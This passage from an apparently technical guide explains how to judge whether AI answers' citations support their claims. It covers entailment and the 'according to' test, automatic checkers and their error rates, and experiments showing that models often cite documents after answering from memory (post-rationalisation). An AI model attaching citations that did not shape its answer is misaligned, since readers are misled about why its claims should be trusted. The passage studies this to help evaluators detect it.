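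Developers should test every aid on both right and wrong answers and report the results separately. An average over both would have hidden the main finding of the HoT study. These tests require planted errors, and people who know they are in a test probably check more carefully than they would at work. Developers can reduce this problem by placing a few known errors among a rater's normal assignments. Planting errors in answers to ordinary readers, such as the haulier, would be dangerous, so for them developers have to rely on volunteers and on records of which sources people open.

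## Whether the quotation supports the claim

An interface can show the haulier the quoted words, but someone still has to decide whether those words support the claim next to them. Doing this by hand is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about $15 an hour for about 15 examples, so comparing 1,000 claims with their evidence would take one person about 67 hours and cost about $1,000. Developers would rather have a program do it, but they need a definition of support before they can measure how often the program is right.

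### Entailment and the "according to" test

Most research on citations treats support as entailment. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must accept the claim. "The bridge is safe for cars" entails that a car can cross safely, but not that a lorry can. Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to predict this relation. They take a premise (here the quotation) and a hypothesis (the claim), and return a score for how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis.

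Taken literally, "must" rules out many claims that most people would accept. Suppose a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer claims that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add the numbers, know that the trilogy consists of those three films, and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. The example comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who propose a standard that people can apply to such cases. A claim s, made at time t, is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the sentence

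"According to P, s"

The developer chooses the level of confidence, and might require a higher level in a medical system than in a film guide. The time matters because a source may stop supporting a claim when circumstances change. "A 20-tonne lorry cannot cross safely" is attributable to the bridge report today, but if someone has replaced the east bearing by next spring, the claim will need a newer source.

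The claim also has to make sense on its own once the time is known. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because nobody can judge it without knowing who "he" is and which year is meant. Rashkin and colleagues therefore judge a sentence's full meaning in its conversation, which linguists call its explicature. If the sentence follows a question about George Harrison's first solo album, its explicature is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Their annotators first decide whether they can interpret a sentence, and only then whether the source supports it.

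The test also works for statements that a source repeats from elsewhere. Suppose an inspection report contains the words "the bridge is safe for all traffic", but only when describing what a 2019 report said. "According to the inspection report, the bridge is safe for all traffic" is then wrong, and the correct version is "According to the inspection report, a 2019 report called the bridge safe for all traffic."

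### Support, relevance and truth

A passage can be relevant without supporting the claim. The first sentence of the bridge report is about the right bridge and its safety, but it doesn't settle whether a lorry may cross. Software that finds relevant passages may therefore not be good at recognising support. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), a combination of automatic scorers agreed well with people about which passages were relevant (0.726, against 0.104 for a random baseline) but was far from the best method for judging whether a passage supported a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs, scoring relevance and factual support separately, and no model was best at both.

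Support is also different from truth, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out of their standard. They treat the quality of the source as a separate question. A supported answer can be false if the inspector was wrong, a problem covered in a later section, and a true answer can be unsupported. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of using ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When the model read five passages before answering, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts, and its citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%), but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences.

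Models asked whether a source supports a claim sometimes judge whether the claim is true instead. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to check support and compared it with GPT-4o-mini on 400 examples built from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The small model scored 82.7 and GPT-4o-mini 48.6, on a scale explained below. According to the paper, GPT-4o-mini relies on what it learned in training when a claim sounds right, while the small model has to cite the source at every step. A checker that relies on its training in this way would probably do worst on plausible claims that have no support in the source, which are the claims a reader most needs it to check.

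### Grades between yes and no

Many claims are neither plainly supported nor plainly unsupported. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes that checkers should name the relation between a statement and its source, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction or support that depends on added assumptions. The table applies these relations to the bridge report and adds two more, partial support and changes of certainty.

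| Claim | Relation to the report | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is "not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is replaced" | direct quotation | yes |
| Until someone replaces the east bearing, lorries over 12 tonnes cannot cross safely | paraphrase | yes |
| Until then, a 20-tonne lorry cannot cross safely | deduction | yes |
| Until then, a 20-tonne coach cannot cross safely | deduction with an assumption: the limit depends on weight, not on the type of vehicle | if the reader grants the assumption |
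| Old reports on this bridge are unreliable | induction from one withdrawn finding | weakly |
| The bridge is safe for cars and cyclists | partial support | for cars only |
| The bridge may be unsafe for lorries above 12 tonnes | lowered certainty | yes, but it understates the danger |
| Once the bearing is replaced, the bridge will be safe for all lorries | raised certainty | no |

The last two rows are difficult for an entailment test. "May be unsafe" follows logically from "not safe", so the claim passes, although a haulier who reads it might take the risk. The last claim fails because "until" only suggests that the danger will end with the repair, though most readers would draw that conclusion. Philosophers of language call this kind of suggestion an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that such cases may need their own categories.

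Their proposal is at an early stage, and they have not yet had people label real examples. They see a problem with the category for added assumptions, because almost any inference can be said to rest on an unstated premise. If annotators used the category that freely, they would put examples in it that belong in the others. A shorter list that people apply consistently may be more useful than a complete one.

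In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), people rated the citations attached to sentences from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating in 62.0% of cases and the lowest in 10.3%, so more than a quarter fell in between. Not all of these are cases of partial support, because the ratings also take account of redundant citations and weak sources.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) introduced AttrScore, a checker that separates two kinds of failure. It labels a claim attributable, extrapolatory (the source doesn't have enough information to judge it) or contradictory (the source conflicts with it). "The council will replace the bearing next year" is extrapolatory because the report gives no date, so the haulier might look for another source. "A 20-tonne lorry can cross today" is contradictory, so the haulier should stay off the bridge.

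### How an automatic check works

Suppose the assistant gives the haulier this answer, with numbers that refer to the four sentences of the bridge report:

> The bridge is not yet safe for lorries above 12 tonnes [1][2]. The 2019 finding that it is safe for all traffic no longer stands [3][4]. The council will replace the east bearing next year [2].

An automatic check typically takes five steps:

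1. Split the answer into claims. Here each sentence is one claim.
2. Restore missing context. In the second claim, "it" becomes "the bridge".
3. Pair each claim with its quotations, joined together if there are several.
4. Score each pair, with an NLI model or with a general language model acting as judge.
5. Compare the score with a threshold. A score at or above it, for example 0.5, counts as support.

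Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change what the answer says. "The bridge is safe for lorries if the east bearing has been replaced" might become "The bridge is safe for lorries" and "The east bearing has been replaced", two claims that the assistant never made. But if a long sentence is left whole, one unsupported detail makes the entire sentence fail the check. Sarkar and colleagues describe the size of the pieces, and the context that has to stay attached to them, as an open question.

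Some sentences need no quotation. In the *CiteEval* data, 87.0% of sentences drew on the retrieved passages. The rest repeated the user's question, reasoned from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. If a checker requires a quotation for a piece of reasoning such as "Therefore you should take another route", it will raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues had a model first identify the sentences that did not draw on the passages, and their automatic ratings agreed much less with human ones when they left this step out. Sentences from the model's own knowledge are harder to handle, because a factual sentence with no source may be what the evaluator wants to find.

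Pronouns cause errors when a program checks sentences one at a time. Xu and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which an NLI model has to judge without knowing that "it" is Newton's first law. They avoid the problem by giving the model all the sentences of the answer together. Pronouns in the source can cause the same problem. Sentence 2 of the bridge report begins with "It", so a strict checker given only that sentence could find the support insufficient because "It" might refer to another bridge.

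A general language model is more flexible than an NLI model at the scoring step because a developer can describe the standard of support in words and ask for reasons, but it also brings biases. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that write long research reports, cites earlier findings that model judges prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own output. The evaluation uses narrow factual criteria and human review to limit these biases. Sarkar and colleagues are less hopeful, citing evidence that even very detailed instructions bring a model's judgements only slightly closer to people's.

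A higher threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but flags more supported ones. A developer who trains a model on the checker's verdicts has to watch the balance between these errors closely. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* measures it as pass-rate drift, the share of pairs the checker passes minus the share that should pass, so a positive drift means the checker is lenient.

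### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues turned these verdicts into two scores for a whole answer in their benchmark ALCE. Their checker, φ, is an NLI model called TRUE. φ(passages, claim) is 1 if the passages entail the claim, and 0 otherwise.

citation recall = (claims that have at least one citation and whose citations together entail them) / (all claims)

citation precision = (citations that belong to a supported claim and are not irrelevant) / (all citations)

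A citation is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- alone, it does not entail the claim
- without it, the claim's other citations still entail the claim

The table applies the definitions to the haulier's answer, treating each sentence of the report as a passage.

| Claim | Citation | Do the claim's citations together entail it? | Does this citation alone? | Do the others without it? | Counts towards precision |
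|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet safe above 12 tonnes | [1] | yes | no | yes | no |
| Not yet safe above 12 tonnes | [2] | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2019 finding no longer stands | [3] | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2019 finding no longer stands | [4] | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bearing replaced next year | [2] | no | no | no others | no |

Two of the three claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%. Sentences 3 and 4 both count, although neither is enough alone, because one identifies the finding and the other shows that it was withdrawn. If the checker decided that the "It" made sentence 2 unclear without sentence 1, [1] would also count and precision would rise to 80%.

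Gao and colleagues do not require the smallest possible set of citations, since readers may welcome several sources for an important claim. But they acknowledge that their formula overlooks partial support. If "The bridge is safe for cars and cyclists" cites only sentence 1, it scores zero for both recall and precision, just as it would if it cited a sentence about a different bridge.

A system can do well on both measures without being useful. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer and had it cite itself, the citation scores were almost perfect. Only their separate fluency measure revealed the problem, because the answers were unnaturally long. Using just the first two sentences of the result kept the citation scores high, but the answers then missed many of the expected facts. Training a model for citation recall alone would probably lead it to copy text and explain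 little.

### How accurate the checkers are

An early study, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at evaluating attribution in answers from Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4 also powered New Bing, so it was partly evaluating its own output, and the paper cautions against too much optimism.

Li and colleagues built a broader test from seven existing datasets that pair claims from generated answers with evidence and a human verdict. They sampled each dataset so that half its claims were supported. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 13,000 examples and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported verdicts. The model scored 77.7% on the four datasets it had trained on and 81.9% on the other three. GPT-4, without this training but with instructions to reason first, scored 73.3% on the first four and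 78.9% on the other three.

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The table shows the results for the trained GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues report errors as shares of all pairs. The error figures in the table are twice theirs because they are shares of each half of the pairs.

| Dataset | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
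| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 61.1% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 82.0% | 13.4% | 22.6% |
| AttributedQA (short factual answers) | 83.9% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 83.9% | 13.0% | 19.0% |

On the specialist questions, where readers most need help, the checker did only somewhat better than chance. Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without the training. In over 66% of them, the model missed a detail such as a number or an event, or failed to draw a simple inference from the evidence.

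These models are now old, and later results are mixed. The *CiteEval* study compared automatic ratings with its own human ratings on 1,000 answers from four models. Its method, in which GPT-4o proposes corrections to the citations and then rates them, had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings of single sentences. The entailment score used for ALCE's citation recall had a correlation of 0.409. The comparison favours CiteEval's method, which uses the same list of corrections and rating guidelines as the human raters. That method is also given every passage the system retrieved, so it can mark down a citation to a weak source when a better one was available, which the entailment score was not designed to do.

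Along with a verdict, SEVA gives the type of error and a suggested correction. For the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and a source with "60% of subjects showed improvement", it finds that "significantly" has no counterpart in the source, labels the error "scope inflation" and suggests deleting the word. Its other error types are numerical exaggeration, negation flip, temporal shift, entity substitution and fabrication. In the bridge report, "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" would be a negation flip and "the west bearing" would be an entity substitution.

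This detail helps people review the verdicts, but the verdicts are not especially accurate. On ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with sources, SEVA scored a macro-F1 of 69.0, close to GPT-4o-mini's 69.8. Two checkers that return only a yes or no, MiniCheck-7B and ClearCheck-8B, scored 81.2 and about 84. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since SEVA was trained on about 5,000 examples and MiniCheck on 57,000. SEVA also flagged too many supported claims (35.9% false positives), which they trace to a training reward that was higher for explaining an error than for finding none.

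A model that checks claims well on one kind of text may do poorly on another. Yuan and colleagues gave a larger version of their model four rounds of extra training on its weak points. The last three rounds raised its score for spotting invented content in the HaluEval benchmark by up to 14.9 points, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA by up to 13.8. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.0 on HaluEval, about what a checker would get by giving every claim the same verdict.

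*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* tested this problem on the same four sources as in the table above. It used AUROC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen supported pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. Some specialised scorers did well on one source but no better than chance on another. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model of mid-2026, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 as a judge. A strong general model therefore looks like the safer choice for unfamiliar text, though at 0.73 it still scores the unsupported pair higher more than a quarter of the time. More recent models may do better.

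### Finding out which step failed

A wrong verdict can come from any of the five steps, and overall accuracy does not show which. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence through a fact-checking system that ran on Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The system searches a collection for passages about a claim, gives the model at most eight, and asks whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. The 293 test claims came from three existing datasets, two based on Wikipedia and one on real claims from the web.

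In the first experiment, the collections held only passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so finding the right one was easy. Of the 228 claims that had evidence, the system got 62 wrong. The search did not miss the evidence for any of these 62. In two cases, the system left part of the evidence out of the text it gave the model, and four were software failures. In the other 56, the model had all the marked evidence and the final verdict was still wrong. More searching did not help, and it took two to nine times as many calls to the model.

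Some of the 56 errors came from rules meant to make the verdicts safer. The system replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the model had not named a passage that backed it, or if a second call could not confirm who had made a reported statement. The rule for reported statements applied to claims containing words such as "said" or "declared". In "35% of revenue goes to states", the program mistook "states" for a verb of speaking and withheld the verdict. On the web claims, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

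In other cases, the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model read the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Eight of ten models tested on identical passages made this kind of error. A developer can catch these errors by comparing the verdict with the model's assessment of each passage, and should then have the verdict worked out again instead of just withholding it.

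The second experiment used all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the loss came from 65 claims that annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence. The system got 16 of these wrong with the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, and 51 wrong with all of Wikipedia. In 48 of the 51, it judged the claim supported or refuted. The loss was mostly not due to failed searches. Having relevant text to read apparently led the model to find an answer in it. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed.

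The claims in this study came ready-made, so it did not measure errors in splitting answers into claims. Measuring those would require people to compare each extracted claim with the original answer before any checking begins. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to the same model again, with settings meant to remove randomness, 20 verdicts changed. Differences of a few points between two checkers may therefore be due to chance.

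### The quotation alone or the whole passage

The verdict can depend on what the checker sees at step 3. For example, an answer might support the claim "A 20-tonne lorry can cross the bridge safely" with the verbatim quotation "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes".

| Text given to the checker | Correct verdict on that text |
|---|---|
| "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" | supported |
| "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is replaced." | contradicted |

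The checker's verdict in the first row is correct for the extract it was given, but that extract leaves out the "not". Only a longer extract will fix this, however good the model is.

Li and colleagues found the same mismatch in their error analysis. The human annotators had often seen the whole web page, while the model received only an extract, and this difference explained about 26.8% of the errors. In some cases the support was spread over the whole page, so no short extract could have contained all of it.

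However, longer passages can be harder for models to judge. In the same benchmark, models without training for the task did better on datasets with short evidence, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored around 80%, than on most with long evidence. The datasets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only reason. But a model that overlooks details will probably overlook more in a longer text.

A developer can run the check twice, once on the quotation and once on the passage around it, and use the combination of results:

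| Quotation supports the claim | Passage supports the claim | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | show both |
| yes | no | reject the claim, since the extract misrepresents its source |
| no | yes | keep the claim and find a better quotation |
| no | no | reject the claim or look for another source |

The second row catches "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes". The third would apply if the assistant correctly told the haulier to stay off the bridge but quoted only "until the east bearing is replaced". A single check on the passage would pass this answer, even though the quotation doesn't support the advice.

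### Why most alarms can be false

Most benchmarks contain about as many unsupported claims as supported ones. Answers from a good assistant contain far fewer unsupported claims, so a larger share of a checker's alarms will be false. Suppose 10% of 1,000 claims are unsupported by their quotations, and a checker is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 80 unsupported claims and 180 supported ones, so about 69% of its alarms would be false.

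| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |

Among the claims that pass, only 20 in 740 are unsupported, or 2.7%, compared with 10% before the check. But 180 of the 260 alarms are false, or 69%. In general, if b is the share of unsupported claims and a the checker's accuracy on both kinds,

share of alarms that are false = (1 − b)(1 − a) / [(1 − b)(1 − a) + b × a]

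With b = 50%, as in AttributionBench, only 20% of the same checker's alarms would be false. With b = 10%, at least half its alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than 8.9% of supported claims while still catching 80% of unsupported ones.

The checker in the example passes 74% of the claims when 90% should pass, a pass-rate drift of −16 points. The effect is worse for whole answers. If an answer contains five supported claims and the errors are independent, the chance that the checker flags none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about two out of three such answers would carry at least one warning.

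The check is still useful as a filter for human reviewers. At the speed that Li and colleagues cite, reviewing the 260 flagged claims would take about 17 hours instead of 67. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would catch 80 of the 100 unsupported claims.

A second automatic check on the flagged claims could reduce the load further. If it were also right 80% of the time and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would leave 64 true and 36 false alarms, and the two checks together would miss 36 unsupported claims. Real checkers tend to fail on the same claims, so a second one removes fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that human annotators had judged supported or refuted. The models answered "not enough information" 22% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, seven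 or more of the ten would almost never have given that answer on the same claim. In fact, seven or more gave it on 26 claims, and none gave it on 76 others. A person may therefore still need to read the claims on which several models agree.

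## Whether the answer was based on the quotation

A support check compares a claim with a passage, so it can't show how the model arrived at the claim. Suppose the assistant tells the haulier "No, not until the east bearing is replaced" and cites sentence 2 of the bridge report. The model may have taken the answer from that sentence. But if its training data included a newspaper article about the bridge, it may have answered from memory and then picked a sentence that agreed, and the haulier would see the same text.

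*ContextCite* (2024) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to write the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the model's prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The paper calls it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a document to support the answer.

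### What GopherCite's order implies

GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, so the probability of the two together splits into two factors:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The first factor does not include the quotation, so quoting cannot have influenced the answer. The quoted passage may have influenced it, because both factors include the documents. Menick and colleagues do not guarantee that the quotation gives the reason for the answer. Their training rewarded agreement between the two, and a sentence picked after the answer was written can agree with it just as well.

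The quotation affected which answer people saw, because the answer was chosen using a reward score that depended partly on the quotation. An answer could therefore be chosen for its good quotation even if the quotation hadn't helped to produce it.

Other systems search for evidence only after writing the answer. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 18% of the papers using external sources took this approach. If the search finds a document that was not in the model's prompt, that document cannot have shaped the answer.

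### Three tests

Researchers can change the documents, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The table shows what each test would look like for the haulier's answer.

| Test | Change to the report | If the model relied on sentence 2 | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | delete sentence 2 | the bearing disappears from the answer | the answer stays the same |
| Alteration | change "east" to "west" | the answer names the west bearing | the answer still names the east bearing |
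| Planting | add "the east bearing is replaced" to sentence 1, which the answer did not cite | the citation stays on sentence 2 | the citation may move to sentence 1 |

The first two tests concern the answer, and the third concerns the citation. In the studies below, models cited passages by number instead of writing out quotations, but quoting by reference relies on the same kind of number.

### Planted words

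Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions that people had typed into Google, using five passages for each. They took a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different passage and asked again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

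These rates have no baseline, because the model might have cited some of the passages even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and subtracted the rate at which it cited the passages without planted words. For retrieved passages that the model had not originally cited, this rate is zero. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks the most probable token. The citation moved to the passage with the planted words in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but in only 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages.

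If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited 79% to 90% of the passages that it had already cited for another sentence after planting. The baseline was 100%, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model cited before planting.

In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

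This shows that the citation can depend on matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the name from the article on Ledger and then attached a citation number by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest a more charitable explanation, that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the doctored one because it contains the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

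Layout can also affect citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026) turned 113 texts from prose into lists without adding, removing or moving a word, and estimated the effect on citations at 6.7 percentage points.

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original, and one was 3.0 points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but the agents were given fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That might make citations steadier, but a model could avoid the penalty and still answer from memory.

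### Altered facts

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the alteration test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

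By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. When the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still wrote that it began in 1037, and cited two passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated 1967. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for the other answers. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the passages.

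The first version of the test gave rates of answering from memory about twice as high for some models, because the researchers had edited the passages but not their titles. A model could read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers would count the answer as coming from memory.

The result also depends on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years away, in 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and reasonably judged it wrong. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the value it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. They say that they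 measure resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest changes come closest to testing where an answer came from.

When the passages and the model's memory agree, either could be enough to produce the answer, and it may be impossible to name one as the source. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of these.

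### Removed passages

The simplest test is to remove the quoted sentence and see whether the answer changes, but this often misleads because the answer may have more than one source. If the assistant still names the east bearing after sentence 2 is removed, it may have ignored the sentence originally, or it may have used the sentence but could also have answered without it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore call a passage necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without it, and sufficient if the model gets it right with that passage alone. In one test with Llama 3 8B, they took the passage that an attribution method had ranked highest for each question. Given alone, these passages recovered 46% of the accuracy that the full set of passages added, but removing them lost only 6%, so a removal test alone would have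 made them look almost irrelevant.

They also compared the rankings of four attribution methods before and after training the model on part of the relevant knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores therefore depended on what the model already knew as well as on the passages.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well removal tests could identify the answers that their alteration test had attributed to the model's memory. Removing passages one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *ContextCite*, which removes many random combinations of sources and estimates the effect of each source, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B.

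Removing passages can also show the influence of those the answer did not cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited documents had only a weak influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is a single example, and a change in the citations counted as influence even if the answer stayed the same.

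### A look inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that nobody can settle the question from inputs and outputs alone, since a model can write identical text for different reasons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

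The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the subject of the question, here Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer word had less influence than expected, which suggests that citing can run partly in parallel with answering. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The detailed analysis covers one small model and short factual questions, so it may not describe how larger models cite in long answers.

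### Selecting the quotation first

A system can reverse GopherCite's order by having the model choose quotations first and then write an answer from them. If the software also removes the documents from the prompt before the second step, the factors become:

P(quotation, answer | question, documents) = P(quotation | question, documents) × P(answer | quotation, question)

The answer can now use the documents only through the quotation. If the order changes but the documents stay in the prompt, the answer can still draw on passages the model did not quote.

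*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a method of this kind. The model selects spans of the source, sorts them into a group for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. According to Hirsch and colleagues, the model is also given the sentences it has already written, so a new sentence can include a detail from an earlier group. The method matched or outperformed existing ones on the tasks tested, and cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half.

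Choosing quotations before answering does not stop the model from using its memory. The haulier's assistant could select sentence 2 and still add that the repair is due in March, because it remembers a newspaper article. Nor does this order show why the model chose those quotations, since it may have settled on an answer while reading and picked sentences to match. An answer can also be based on a quotation and still be wrong, as it would be if the assistant selected only "the 2019 report said the bridge is safe for all traffic" and then told the haulier to cross.

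A system that searches for its own documents can also go wrong before it quotes anything. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that an agent's early findings affect its later queries and when it stops searching. Its answer may then be based on quotations that are all accurate but come from an unrepresentative set of documents.

Writing only from selected evidence can also make an answer less accurate. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that combines a draft answer with separately selected evidence. When the researchers left out the draft, the final answers became substantially less correct, while citation quality fell less.

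### Whether the evaluator should care

One view is that how the model arrived at an answer doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. The haulier needs to know whether sentence 2 is genuine, current and about this bridge, and can check this without knowing how the model works. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the related point that the sources supporting a statement would be the same if a different model had written it. People also look for evidence after forming a view, and a lawyer's argument is no weaker because the lawyer found the case after deciding what to argue.

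Checking whether a quotation supports an answer works best when the person checking can judge this unaided. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine are often too complex for a simple check, so users need to know whether the model used them. A specialist's quotation reassures a patient partly because the patient assumes the specialist reasoned from it. If a model adds a quotation after reaching its answer, that reassurance is misplaced, even if the quotation supports the answer.

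Knowing which sentence led to an answer also helps when the answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant misreads sentence 2 and claims that only 12 lorries may cross. A support check would find no sentence that supports the claim. *ContextCite* explains that a method for finding causes could identify the misread sentence, which would help someone correct the error.

Whether the answer was based on the quotation matters mainly because an evaluator may need to predict what the model will do next. If the council replaces the bearing and issues a new report, an assistant that relies on the report will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may repeat the old answer and cite the new report. A developer who has seen only correct, well-supported answers about the old report cannot tell these assistants apart, and updating the documents will correct only the first one's answers.

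The alteration test is more useful for this purpose than removal or planting because it directly measures whether answers follow changes in the documents, without having to settle what happened inside the model. A developer could make small, plausible changes to the titles and text of a sample of documents and report how often the answers follow the changes.

The test is much less useful for judging a single answer in a live system, where the evaluator usually cannot edit the source and run the model again. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect answers from memory by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. Their signal reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but even at its best only 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. Their alteration test also works only on answers that contain a number to replace. About 70% of the answers to short factual questions did, compared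 with 16.5% of longer explanations, so the rates are weak evidence about answers that consist mainly of reasoning.

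## How accurate quotations can still mislead

An assistant may take its answer straight from a genuine quotation and still be wrong. To get from "these words are in the report" to "this claim is true", an evaluator has to accept six premises:

1. The words are in the document.
2. The document is genuine and current.
3. In context, the words say what they seem to say.
4. What they say supports the claim.
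5. The source is right.
6. Nothing left out outweighs the quoted words.

An accurate quotation can mislead if the document is out of date or if other passages contradict the quoted one. Neither problem would matter if the source were right and the quoted words meant what they seem to mean and entailed the claim, because the claim would then be true. But few quotations entail a whole claim, and evaluators can't always check whether the source is right. A haulier reading about a bearing, for example, may be unable to inspect it. Evaluators therefore have to trust the source, and they have less reason to do so if it is out of date or contradicts the quoted passage elsewhere.

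A string check covers only the first of the six premises. If each premise independently held 95% of the time, all six would hold 73.5% of the time (0.95⁶), and a perfect string check would raise this only to 77.4% (0.95⁵). The 95% is an invented figure and real failures are probably not independent, but an answer can still be wrong even if all its quotations pass a string check.

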